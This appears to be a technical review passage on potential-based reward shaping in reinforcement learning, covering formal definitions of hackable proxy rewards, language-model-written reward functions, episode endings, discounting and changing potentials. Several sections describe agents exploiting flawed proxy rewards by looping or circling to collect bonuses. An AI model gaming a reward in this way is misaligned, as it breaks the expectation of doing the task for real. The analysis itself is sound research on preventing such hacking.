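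One method uses the level as a learning target rather than as a reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning action values, normally moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), which shifts as the estimates change. Edwards and Isbell replaced this target with γV(s′), so the agent prefers the action that leads to the next state with the highest value. In state 3 it compares 0.9 for going right with 0.729 for going left, and goes right. The values don't accumulate from step to step, so the agent gains nothing by shuttling back and forth.

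This method has no protection against errors in the value estimates. If the network gave state 2 a value of 1.2, the agent would turn back from state 3 every time. Edwards and Isbell warned that the agent could get stuck in locally suboptimal areas wherever the values were wrong. Their other method therefore uses γV(s′) − V(s) as the only reward, so an error in the value of state 2 cancels when the agent leaves that state. Because the goal keeps a value of 1, the rewards of an agent that arrives after T steps add up to γᵀ − V(s₀), compared with −V(s₀) for an agent that never arrives. The shaping term thus also rewards reaching the goal, which it could not do if the terminal potential were zero.

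They tested both methods in CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The values came from 1,000 episodes played by an agent that had already trained for 2.5 million steps. The new agents learned on easy levels that were not in those demonstrations. Over five runs, each on a different level, both methods learned significantly faster than standard reinforcement learning. This is early evidence that learned values can guide an agent in either form. Neither method summed the value estimates themselves as reward, so the experiment did not test the failure in the corridor.

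### When a proxy is hackable

The shaped reward in these examples is a proxy, a reward that stands in for the one the designer cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy can mislead. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The two are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

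J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises the return under R₂ and lowers it under R₁. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that raising the return under one can never lower it under the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If all three rooms matter equally, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses a true preference between two sets of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much. A proxy that ignores how much each room matters can also be hackable. If the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives 1 for each room ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above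 the kitchen alone, worth 3.

In the corridor, rewarding the agent with the level of V* produces a hackable pair, because the task reward and the shaped reward rank finishing and shuttling in opposite orders. The step bonus of 0.1 also produces a hackable pair, although it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. From state 2, endless shuttling has a task return of 0 and a shaped return of 0.53. An agent that goes right one time in ten and otherwise left occasionally reaches G, so its task return is about 0.017, but its shaped return is below 0.12. The shaped reward therefore ranks these two poor policies in the wrong order. This is compatible with policy invariance because hackability depends on every comparison between policies in the set, not only on which policies are best.

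Unhackability is a very demanding condition. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial if it gives all policies the same return, and prove that if two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on the set of all stationary policies (those that choose actions by the current state alone), they must rank all of these policies identically. The argument is simplest if we also allow policies that choose at random between other policies at the start of an episode. Two unhackable, non-trivial rewards share a best policy and a worst policy. Let π_λ follow the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Its return rises steadily with λ under both rewards, so any policy π has the same return as some π_α under R₁ and some π_β under R₂. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, which makes the pair hackable. Therefore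 α and β must be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank the policies identically.

A coin toss at the start is not a stationary policy, so the full proof uses the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Returns are linear in these counts, which gives the same result. This result still holds if we consider only policies within some margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

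*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, in a given environment, a proxy ranks all policies as the task reward does exactly when the two rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and what *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action flips a fair coin and the task gives 1 for either result, the proxy could give 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Together with the theorem from Skalse and colleagues, this result implies that any non-trivial proxy that differs from the task reward in any other way puts at least one pair of stationary policies in the wrong order.

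The 1999 converse involves finding, for a given shaping term, an environment and a task reward where that term does harm. Here the environment and the task reward are also given, and the search is for two policies. This is why the step bonus counts as hackable in the same corridor where it was safe.

Restricting the set of policies can remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any task reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the task reward. The deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, are such a set. A deterministic agent that starts in state 2 of the corridor either walks straight to the goal or never arrives. With a bonus of 0.1, walking to the goal also has the highest shaped return, so the pair of rewards is unhackable on this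 set, but with a bonus of 0.3 it is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It treats a policy that does well on the task but badly on the proxy as seriously as the reverse, although training on the proxy is unlikely to produce such a policy. Training on a hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier work in which Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for nine settings, and training on them led to reward hacking in five.

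*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition, which compares the result of optimisation with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise calls this less strict than the 2022 definition. With the randomly moving agent as the base policy, the step bonus of 0.1 is not hackable, because its optimal policy finishes. V* given as a level is hackable. It correlates positively with the task reward, since no move earns more than entering G, but its optimal policy has a task return of 0, while the random agent gets about 0.74 from state 3.

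### Reward functions written by language models

Language models now design some shaping rewards, and experiments can test whether they repeat the mistake from the bicycle example. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards as code and trained agents on them. One of the tasks was DoorKey-8×8, a grid in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At the end of training, agents succeeded in 2.3 percent of episodes with the sparse task reward alone and in an average of 58.3 percent with reward functions that the model wrote in a single attempt, though the results varied enormously from one function to another.

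Wang and colleagues found two recurring kinds of failure and a rarer third. Only one, which they call reward flooding, comes from repeated per-step bonuses. One function for DoorKey-8×8 added 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles collecting it, with a success rate of about 5 percent. With their discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total of these bonuses can reach 2 if the agent keeps moving forward. Another function gave 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The bonus for holding the key can add up to 1, four times the reward for opening the door.

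The other recurring failure was misuse of the program's interface, such as using the wrong action numbers or reading information that the environment did not provide. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent. Neither problem is related to loops, and a guarantee of policy invariance would not have solved either one. The classification is based on a qualitative audit, so it does not give a reliable estimate of how common each kind of failure was.

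The study also tried to repair the functions. After a short trial run, the language model received its own code, the results and a list of common mistakes, including an instruction not to add per-step bonuses, and wrote a new version. Success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6 percent, compared with 68.6 percent when the model received only the numerical results and a request to improve. Removing per-step bonuses may not explain the whole difference, because the list also covered interface errors and weak bonuses. In a stricter comparison, the model got the list and a complete description of the interface before its first attempt. Repeated correction then made no statistically clear difference for any of the three language models tested.

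Flooding is harder to detect automatically than the corridor example suggests. Wang and colleagues flagged any function whose average shaped return was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20 percent. An agent that loops to collect shaping reward would produce this pattern, but so can an agent that is still learning. On a task called KeyCorridor, removing the check raised success from 71 to 100 percent, though with only three runs with the check and three without. In simulated running tasks, which have no success criterion, the success rate was always zero, so the warning appeared after every trial and the language model kept deleting useful parts of the reward.

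After three revisions, the function with the key-holding bonus had a success rate of 99 percent. It was still not potential-based. It kept the one-time rewards for the key and the door, dropped the reward for holding the key, and added a penalty for standing still too long. An agent gains nothing by repeating a loop for a reward it can collect only once, but as Wang and colleagues point out, such a reward can still change which route the agent prefers. The best route in DoorKey passes through the key and the door anyway, but in a task with an open path to the goal, the same bonuses could send the agent on a detour.

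## Episode endings, discounting and potentials that change

Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes in an endless task, but most training uses episodes that end, and the agent's actions determine where and when. The terms in between cancel only if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state exactly equals the amount added when it arrived. They don't cancel if the discount factor is wrong or the potential changes between arrival and departure.

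### The potential of an ending

Suppose the corridor has an exit, X, to the left of state 1, so that going left from state 1 now ends the episode with a reward of 0. The goal, G, is clearly better, but the shaped return is higher for the exit if X has a potential of 2 and G has a potential of 0. Before subtracting Φ(s₀), which is the same for both routes, leaving at once from state 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while walking to the goal is worth 0.81. Even from state 3, walking back to the exit is worth 0.729 × 2, or about 1.46, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. The potentials of states 1, 2 and 3 don't affect the comparison because they cancel.

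The shaping term here has the form that the theorem requires, but stopping the episode causes a problem. In the mathematical model, an agent that enters a terminal state stays there forever and receives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 on every further step. Discounted back to the start, these deductions total −1.8, which cancels the gain. Training software stops at the exit, so it never makes the deductions. Setting Φ(X) = 0 has the same effect as making them all at once on the last step.

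In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) derives the term that shaping leaves in the return when an episode ends, and concludes that the potential must be zero wherever a trajectory stops. In one example, one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the exit with no reward gives the higher return whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

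Two weaker rules are not sufficient. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. The sum of shaping rewards then ends one state sooner, at γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}), so the agent can choose an ending based on the potential of the state before it. If Φ(1) = 2 and every other potential is zero, leaving through X from state 1 is worth 2 under this rule, while the goal is still worth 0.81.

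The other idea is to give all endings the same potential C. With γ below 1, the leftover term γᵀC still depends on how soon the episode ends. If C is 5, leaving from state 1 is worth 4.5, slightly more than walking to the goal, which is worth 0.81 + 0.729 × 5, or about 4.46. If C is below about −1.11, the agent does best by never finishing. A common constant is harmless only without discounting, as Grześ shows for tasks in which every episode ends.

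### What the zero rule does to the last step

Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. In the corridor, that gives Φ(1) = −3, Φ(2) = −2 and Φ(3) = −1, with zero at both endings. If X is now a pit, stepping into it from state 1 gives a shaping reward of 0 − (−3) = 3, while stepping towards the goal gives only 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2. The whole walk to the goal has a discounted return of 3.81, so the goal is still better by 0.81, as it was before shaping. But the agent receives the 3 immediately and has to learn that the other direction leads to a higher return.

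Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, work out the same effect for LavaCrossing, a small grid where the agent must find the single opening in a line of lava. Their potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway along, a step into the lava gives about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. Agents with this potential died more often early in training.

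Adding a constant to every non-terminal potential can remove the bonus for dying, but it can also make the reward for reaching the goal negative. With 4 added in the corridor, the potentials are 1, 2 and 3. Falling into the pit now gives −1, but the step into G gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent's first success looks like a punishment. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) avoids this by keeping the learned potential between 0 and 0.9 when the goal reward is 1, so the last step always has a positive reward.

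Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that adding a constant c to only the non-terminal potentials lowers the return of every episode that reaches a terminal state by exactly c, and that an endless episode also loses c in the limit. The shift therefore doesn't change the incentive to end an episode when the agent maximizes the full discounted return. Bahrpeyma warns that it does change this incentive, which is true for an agent that reacts mainly to the next few rewards, and for episodes that a time limit cuts off after T steps, which lose only c(1 − γᵀ).

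### Time limits and planning horizons

A time limit can stop an episode in a state that is not otherwise terminal. The right potential for that state depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If a game lasts a fixed number of moves, nothing follows the last one, and the final state needs a potential of zero. Grześ notes that the same state can keep its ordinary potential in trajectories that pass through it.

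Often the time limit is there only to make training convenient, and the task would have continued. A careful learner then adds its estimate of the last state's value to the return, and that state should keep its potential. Suppose training stops after two steps, Φ(3) = 5 and all other potentials are zero. An agent that walks right from state 1 is in state 3 at the cut-off, one step away from a reward of 1, so its walk is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. With shaping, the second step gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is 4.05 after discounting. State 3 is worth 1 − 5 = −4 in the shaped task, which is −3.24 after discounting, so the total is again 0.81.

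Mixing the two treatments gives the walk the wrong value. If the program sets Φ(3) to zero at the cut-off but still adds the estimate of −4, the walk is worth −3.24, and the agent learns to stay away from the goal. If the program keeps the potential but leaves out the estimate, the walk is worth 4.05, mostly because the agent was in the right place at the cut-off.

The error is small when the step limit is long. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential when an episode reaches its limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted potential left in the return is at most 0.04 times the largest absolute potential. Shaping therefore changes the difference in return between any two policies by at most twice that amount.

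When a planner looks ahead only to a certain point, that point acts as an ending, and the potential left over there can be useful. R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, assumes that anything it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible return, so its plans in effect stop at the first unknown state. If unknown states have a potential of zero, shaping does not affect where R-max explores. If they have positive potentials, the planner favors those with higher potentials.

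Grześ proves that R-max stays optimistic about unknown states as long as their potentials are not negative and true terminal states have a potential of zero. All other potentials can be arbitrary. An earlier analysis by Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov required every potential to be at least as high as the optimal value. Grześ attributes this requirement to a term that should not have been in their formula.

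### The learner's own discount factor

The shaping term must use the same γ as the learner. It is easy to leave it out and reward the plain difference in potential, but

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets does not change which policies are optimal. The rest adds 1 − γ times the potential to the reward on every step, so the agent can collect more reward by staying where the potential is high.

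If an agent can stand still next to the goal, it gets a plain difference of zero forever by doing so, while finishing earns the goal reward minus Φ(s). Stopping short is better if Φ(s) is larger than the goal reward. In the corridor the agent cannot stand still in state 3, but it can shuttle between states 3 and 2. With potentials of 1, 2 and 3, finishing from state 3 is worth 1 − 3 = −2, and shuttling is worth −1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + …, or about −0.53, so the agent never enters G. With γ restored, shuttling is worth −3 and finishing is better by 1, as it is without shaping.

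With a smaller potential, the agent may still finish despite the mistake. If Φ is V*, finishing from state 3 is worth 0 and shuttling is worth about −0.05, so finishing is still better, but by only about 0.05 instead of 1.

Grześ explains the role of γ by counting visits. Under any policy, the discounted number of times the agent is in a state equals γ times the discounted number of arrivals there, plus the probability of starting there, which no policy can change. When the correct shaping term is summed, each state's potential is multiplied by the difference between these two counts, so the total is the same for every policy. Without the γ, the total also depends on a share of the arrivals, and the policy controls how many there are.

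The undiscounted total of rewards is a poor measure of success, and it can make the correct form look wrong. As with the loops discussed earlier, an agent that only turns round or bumps into a wall where the potential is negative receives a small positive reward, (γ − 1)Φ(s). In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, an agent that stays as far from the goal as it started collects about 3.24 over 324 steps, while a successful episode of 20 steps collects about 0.1.

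### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential can contain only what the designer knew before training. One that improves during training changes the reward while the agent is learning from it, and researchers used to think that the potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. Let Φ_k be the potential in force at step k, and let the shaping term be

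F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The agent receives γΦ_{k+1}(s′) when it arrives in s′ at step k + 1 and loses Φ_{k+1}(s′) when it leaves. Because both terms use the potential from step k + 1, the discounted sum of shaping rewards telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀) however the potential changes over time, provided that the potentials stay bounded and terminal states keep a potential of zero.

Shaping rewards may not cancel if the program updates a state's potential between the agent's arrival and its departure. Suppose the program adds 5 to the reward when the agent arrives in state 2, because Φ(2) is 5, then lowers Φ(2) to 3 and subtracts only 3 when the agent leaves. If the potential of a state drops after every visit, as it would if it measured novelty, the agent gains extra reward each time. The program can prevent this by storing the potential it used on arrival and subtracting that value on departure.

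Devlin and Kudenko tested the result on a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the potential never settled. Another version drew a number between zero and the distance to the goal, which tended to pull the agent away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions, both kinds of agent learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. Because these potentials carried no useful information, the experiment tests the guarantee but doesn't show whether changing potentials can speed up learning.

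For Q-learning, Wiewiora showed that a fixed potential has the same effect as setting the initial estimate of every action in state s to Φ(s), if the agent chooses actions by the differences between their estimates. Initial estimates cannot reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because the later changes are not known when training begins.

### Stored transitions

Many algorithms keep past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from each of them many times. The potential may change between uses. Bahrpeyma distinguishes several ways of handling this, only one of which breaks the sum outright.

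The broken version uses the old potential for the state the agent left and the new potential for the state it entered. Suppose all non-terminal potentials in the corridor have risen by 1 since the program stored the transitions. The reward for every stored move between states 1, 2 and 3 is then 0.9 too high, while the reward for the move into G is unaffected because G's potential stays at zero. Over an endless walk, the discounted extra rewards add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while finishing from state 3 earns a task reward of only 1, so the agent learns to stay out of G.

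Keeping the original shaping rewards preserves their sum along the trajectory that produced them. But the learner samples transitions from many different times rather than replaying that trajectory in order, and these transitions may not be comparable. If the agent tried going left from state 2 when Φ(2) was 0, and going right when Φ(2) was 5, the stored reward for going right includes a deduction of 5 that the reward for going left doesn't. The learner has to average over many such differences, and its target keeps changing as new data arrive.

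The program can instead recompute both potentials with the current version. All the stored rewards then fit one fixed potential, and the original theorem applies until the next update. Müller and Kudenko do this with a potential learned from images. They use a vision-language model to label which of two images is closer to the goal, train the potential on those labels, and recalculate every shaping reward in the buffer after each update. They cite the 2012 result for their guarantee, but in Bahrpeyma's terms their learner solves a series of tasks, each with a fixed potential. The tasks have the same optimal policies but different shaped values, so the critic has to adjust after every update.

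Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time, which wastes data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience avoid the problem of old transitions, but their reward still changes over time.

### When the potential depends on the learner

The 2012 proof makes no assumption about why the potential changes. Bahrpeyma argues that the reason matters for what the result means. If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, we can add the step number to the state and obtain an ordinary decision process, in which the optimal policies are the same with and without shaping. If the potential depends on a summary such as visit counts, we can add that summary to the state instead.

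A potential may also depend on the learner's own parameters, as when an agent uses its current value estimate as the potential. The reward for a move then depends on what the agent has learned so far. To describe this as a decision process, we would have to add all those parameters to the state, and the claim of invariance would apply to that much larger process. According to Bahrpeyma, this does not imply invariance in the original task.

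If the program pairs the potentials correctly, the sum of the shaping rewards still telescopes along every actual history, however the potentials were produced, so the agent cannot profit from a loop as the circling bicycle did. But there is no single shaped task with a fixed reward for each move, whose optimal policies we could compare with the original ones. The learner is also not guaranteed to converge, because its estimates both depend on the reward and change it.

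### Several agents

Lu and colleagues proved that shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, but a game may have several, and shaping can change which one the players reach.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed this with a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks a or b, and both get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either letter. Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72 percent of cases. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100 percent, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0.

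Even with the bad potential, the agents settled on the safe branch, which was already an equilibrium, and never on the mismatch. They did settle on the mismatch when Devlin and Kudenko replaced the potential with plain bonuses for entering certain states, including 30 for the mismatch. A bad potential only slows a single agent's learning, but it can permanently keep several agents from reaching the better outcome.

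The rule about endings applies here too. Lu and colleagues assumed a potential of zero in terminal states without saying why. Grześ takes the same game, stops it after two moves and gives the mismatch a large potential M. Without discounting, the mismatch is worth M − 10 to each agent. If M is above 20, neither agent gains by switching to a match, so the mismatch becomes a new equilibrium.

### Agents that see only part of the state

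Telescoping does not depend on what the agent can see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only part of the state. The best policy among those that use only the visible part remains the best with shaping, apart from the effect of the small leftover term at a time limit.

The potential may use information that the agent lacks. The agents in this study have no memory and see a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares, while the program calculates the potential from the full map. Devlin and Kudenko expect the equilibria of a game to stay the same even if the potential depends on the agents' observations instead of the full state.

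Learning may still become harder. Suppose states 1 and 2 of the corridor look the same to the agent, with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 5. A step from state 1 to state 2 gives a shaping reward of 4.5 and the step back gives −5, but the agent cannot tell from its observation which to expect. Its critic has to estimate V − Φ, which differs by about 5 between the two states, although V itself hardly differs.

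## Why value estimates make good potentials

No potential can change which policies are optimal, so a designer can choose Φ purely to speed up learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* suggests a Φ that approximates the optimal value function, V*. If Φ equaled V* exactly, an agent could act optimally by looking only one step ahead.

### The optimal values as a potential

With Φ = V*, every step to the right in the corridor has a total reward of 0, while going left gives −0.081 in state 1, −0.171 in state 2 and −0.19 in state 3. An agent that compares only the next rewards therefore walks straight to the goal. Without shaping, the same agent would see a difference between left and right only in state 3.

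These penalties equal the advantages of going left, and the same relation holds in any environment. The shaped reward is now the TD error of V*, so its average for action a in state s is the optimal advantage:

Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

When the potential Φ equals the optimal value function V*, the optimal values of the shaped task, V* − Φ, are zero in every state. The shaped reward then averages 0 for an optimal action and less for any other. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the gain in value from one state to the next the "opportunity value" and proves that using it as the shaping reward makes feedback from a single step enough to choose well.

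A single reward can still be misleading when outcomes are random. Suppose going right from state 3 works 80 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, so V*(3) is about 0.976. Going right gives a reward of about 0.024 when it works and −0.098 when it fails. The average reward is zero, but the agent has to try going right several times to find that out.

No designer has V* at the start, since computing it means solving the task. An estimate with errors can do much of the same work. If Φ(s) = V*(s) + e(s), the average shaped reward becomes

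A*(s, a) + γE[e(s′)] − e(s)

The last term is the same for every action in s, so a one-step comparison goes wrong only if the errors in the possible next states differ by enough to outweigh the gap in advantage. Potentials of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are far below the true values in the corridor, yet they still lead a one-step agent straight to the goal. The agent turns back in state 3 only if 0.9Φ(2) exceeds the reward of 1 for finishing, which requires Φ(2) to be above about 1.11.

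An agent that learns full returns must instead learn V* − Φ, which is minus the error in the potential. If Φ = V*, the agent has nothing to learn about the optimal values, but under the potential with Φ(2) = 5, it must learn that state 2 is worth −4.1 in the shaped task.

### A head start for Q-learning

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that in Q-learning the potential acts only as an initial guess at the values. Suppose one agent receives shaping rewards and starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a), while another receives only the task reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same experience, they make the same changes to their estimates.

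The proof goes one update at a time. Suppose the two agents have made the same changes so far, and write Q for the first agent's current table, so that the second agent's is Q + Φ. After a step from s to s′ with task reward r, the first agent's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the second agent's error is

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) does not depend on a′, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two expressions become identical. The agents then make the same update, and the argument applies again to the next step.

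In the corridor with Φ = V*, an agent with shaping whose action values start at zero gets an error of −0.171 from its first step left in state 2. An agent without shaping that starts with V*(s) for both actions gets the same error, 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. For both agents, the estimate for the optimal action is already right, and only the estimate for going left needs correcting.

Equal updates lead to equal behaviour if the agents choose actions by the differences between their estimates within a state. Most common rules do this, whether they always take the action with the highest estimate or occasionally move at random. But if an agent picked actions in proportion to their estimates, adding a potential would change its behaviour. With estimates of 1 and 2, it would choose the better action two times in three, but after a potential of 10 raised them to 11 and 12, it would choose the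 two actions almost equally often.

Wiewiora concludes that, when the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state, a designer should initialize the table with the potential instead of shaping the rewards. This is harder with a neural network, because the estimates for different states share parameters and can't be set one by one. Shaping rewards may then be the more practical way to supply the same knowledge.

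The equivalence also means that a poorly chosen potential carries the same risk as poorly chosen initial value estimates, as Wiewiora points out. In tasks where the agent must find a goal, estimates that start below the true values can make the number of steps it takes to first reach the goal exponential in the size of the task. If the estimates start too high, an agent in a deterministic environment needs only a polynomial number of steps, because each action that turns out worse than estimated makes it more likely to try another.

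### Matching the potential to the first estimates

Even V* can be a poor guide if the agent's initial estimates are wrong, because the potential is added to them. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) demonstrated this in a 25 × 25 grid with Φ = V*. Agents whose estimates all started at 1 or at −1 did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 improved quickly but took longer to become reliable. Starting only 0.01 away from zero, on what Müller and Kudenko call the pessimistic side, solved this problem.

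The reason lies in the first update. If every estimate starts at Q₀, a move between non-terminal states raises the estimate for its action when the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the reward is below. In the corridor with Q₀ = 1, this threshold is 0.1. Correct moves give 0, so trying one lowers its estimate, and the agent keeps switching to actions it has tried less. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.1. Bumping into the wall in state 1 gives −0.081, which raises the estimate for that action, so the agent tends to repeat it. For any Q₀ between −0.81 and 0, the first try raises the estimate of every correct move and lowers that of every mistake. If Q₀ is exactly 0, a correct move leaves its estimate unchanged, so the agent cannot tell it from an action it has never tried.

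Resetting the initial estimates of a neural network is awkward, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding a constant K to every non-terminal potential adds −(1 − γ)K to the reward of every move between non-terminal states. If the task gives the same reward r for every ordinary step, the choice

K = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀

puts the threshold where the potential alone decides which moves look good. With no step reward and Q₀ = 1, for example, K is −1.

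They tested the rule in a grid of the same size, with a potential based on distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched their initial estimates. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift again worked best, but in some runs the agent never learned. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the rule gives K = −20, so every episode ends with a shaping reward of about 20. The program also set the potential to zero when an episode reached its limit of 250 steps, so some agents kept returning to places where an earlier episode had reached that limit.

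Two tests with neural networks gave looser support. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill and each step carries a penalty of 1, the shift that cancels this penalty gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and gets a reward of 1 per step, every shift that lowered the rewards or left them unchanged beat learning without shaping, and every shift that raised them kept performance near zero.

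Discounting sets another limit. Where the potential is positive, a small improvement can still have a negative shaping reward, because γΦ(s′) may be less than Φ(s). With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, a move has to raise the potential by more than about 0.005 for the shaping reward to be positive. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that each step of progress raises the potential by a large enough proportion to offset the discount.

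### Distance as an estimate of value

A rough estimate of V* is often easy to write down. For its first experiments, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* uses a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step costs 1, there is no discounting, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent that heads for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so it needs roughly its distance divided by 0.8 steps. This gives the potential

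Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical moves.

Away from the edges of the grid, an attempt to move towards the goal is worth 0 on average under this estimate, because the step gives a reward of −1 and the expected gain in potential is 0.8/0.8 = 1. An attempt to move away averages −2. The experiments also include half of this potential, which is clearly wrong as an estimate of value. The averages are then −0.5 and −1.5, so moving towards the goal still looks better, but by 1 instead of 2.

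In a second task, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal, and the state records which flags it already has. If n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal, the potential is

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

It assumes that the five stages take equally long and that the agent is halfway through the current one. With t = 20, the potential rises from −18 to −14 when the agent picks up the first flag, so the agent gets a shaping reward of 4 then and none while walking between flags. A second version uses a more finely tuned estimate. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains in these grid tasks as large, but adds that such potentials depend on somebody knowing where the goal is.

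### Why early feedback saves time

Two lines of theory try to explain how much time a good estimate can save. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, start from the delay between a decision and reliable information about it. They define the reward horizon, H, as the number of steps an agent must look ahead to find the best first action. The agent must also be able to tell the best plan from the others in a reasonable number of trials, so very noisy rewards do not count as information.

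Without shaping, the reward horizon in the corridor is 3, because an agent in state 1 has to look three steps ahead to see any reward. In a corridor of twenty states, it is 20. Shaping with Φ = V* reduces the horizon to 1 in both cases.

Laud and DeJong built a simple algorithm that uses a short horizon. In each new state, the agent tries every plan of H steps often enough to identify the best one, and fixes the first action of that plan. It then follows the actions it has fixed until it reaches another new state. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H, because the number of plans does. In a corridor of twenty states, there are two plans of one move but about a million plans of 20 moves. For a given horizon, the number of episodes depends on the states that a good policy visits rather than the total number of states, because the agent never has to learn about the rest.

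They also trained a simulated two-legged walker with ordinary Q-learning and varied how long the agent waited for its shaping reward. The walker took 1,400 episodes to first average 11 metres with feedback after every action, 2,700 with feedback after every five actions, 4,500 with feedback after every fifteen, and 7,000 without shaping. Delay may not explain the whole difference, because longer intervals also reduced the total shaping reward. At the end of each interval, the walker received the average of its shaping rewards, not their sum.

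Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, ask instead how much of the environment the agent has to explore. An agent that knows nothing about possible returns has to treat every untried action as if it might lead to the best conceivable result. Their agent starts with an estimate Ṽ that is accurate to within a factor β, so that

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The agent makes its bonus for trying unfamiliar actions proportional to the estimate Ṽ instead of the highest conceivable return. It also caps its own value estimates at βṼ(s), so it soon stops trying actions that cannot be the best. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of a maze can ignore most of the left half if the estimate shows that the goal lies to the right.

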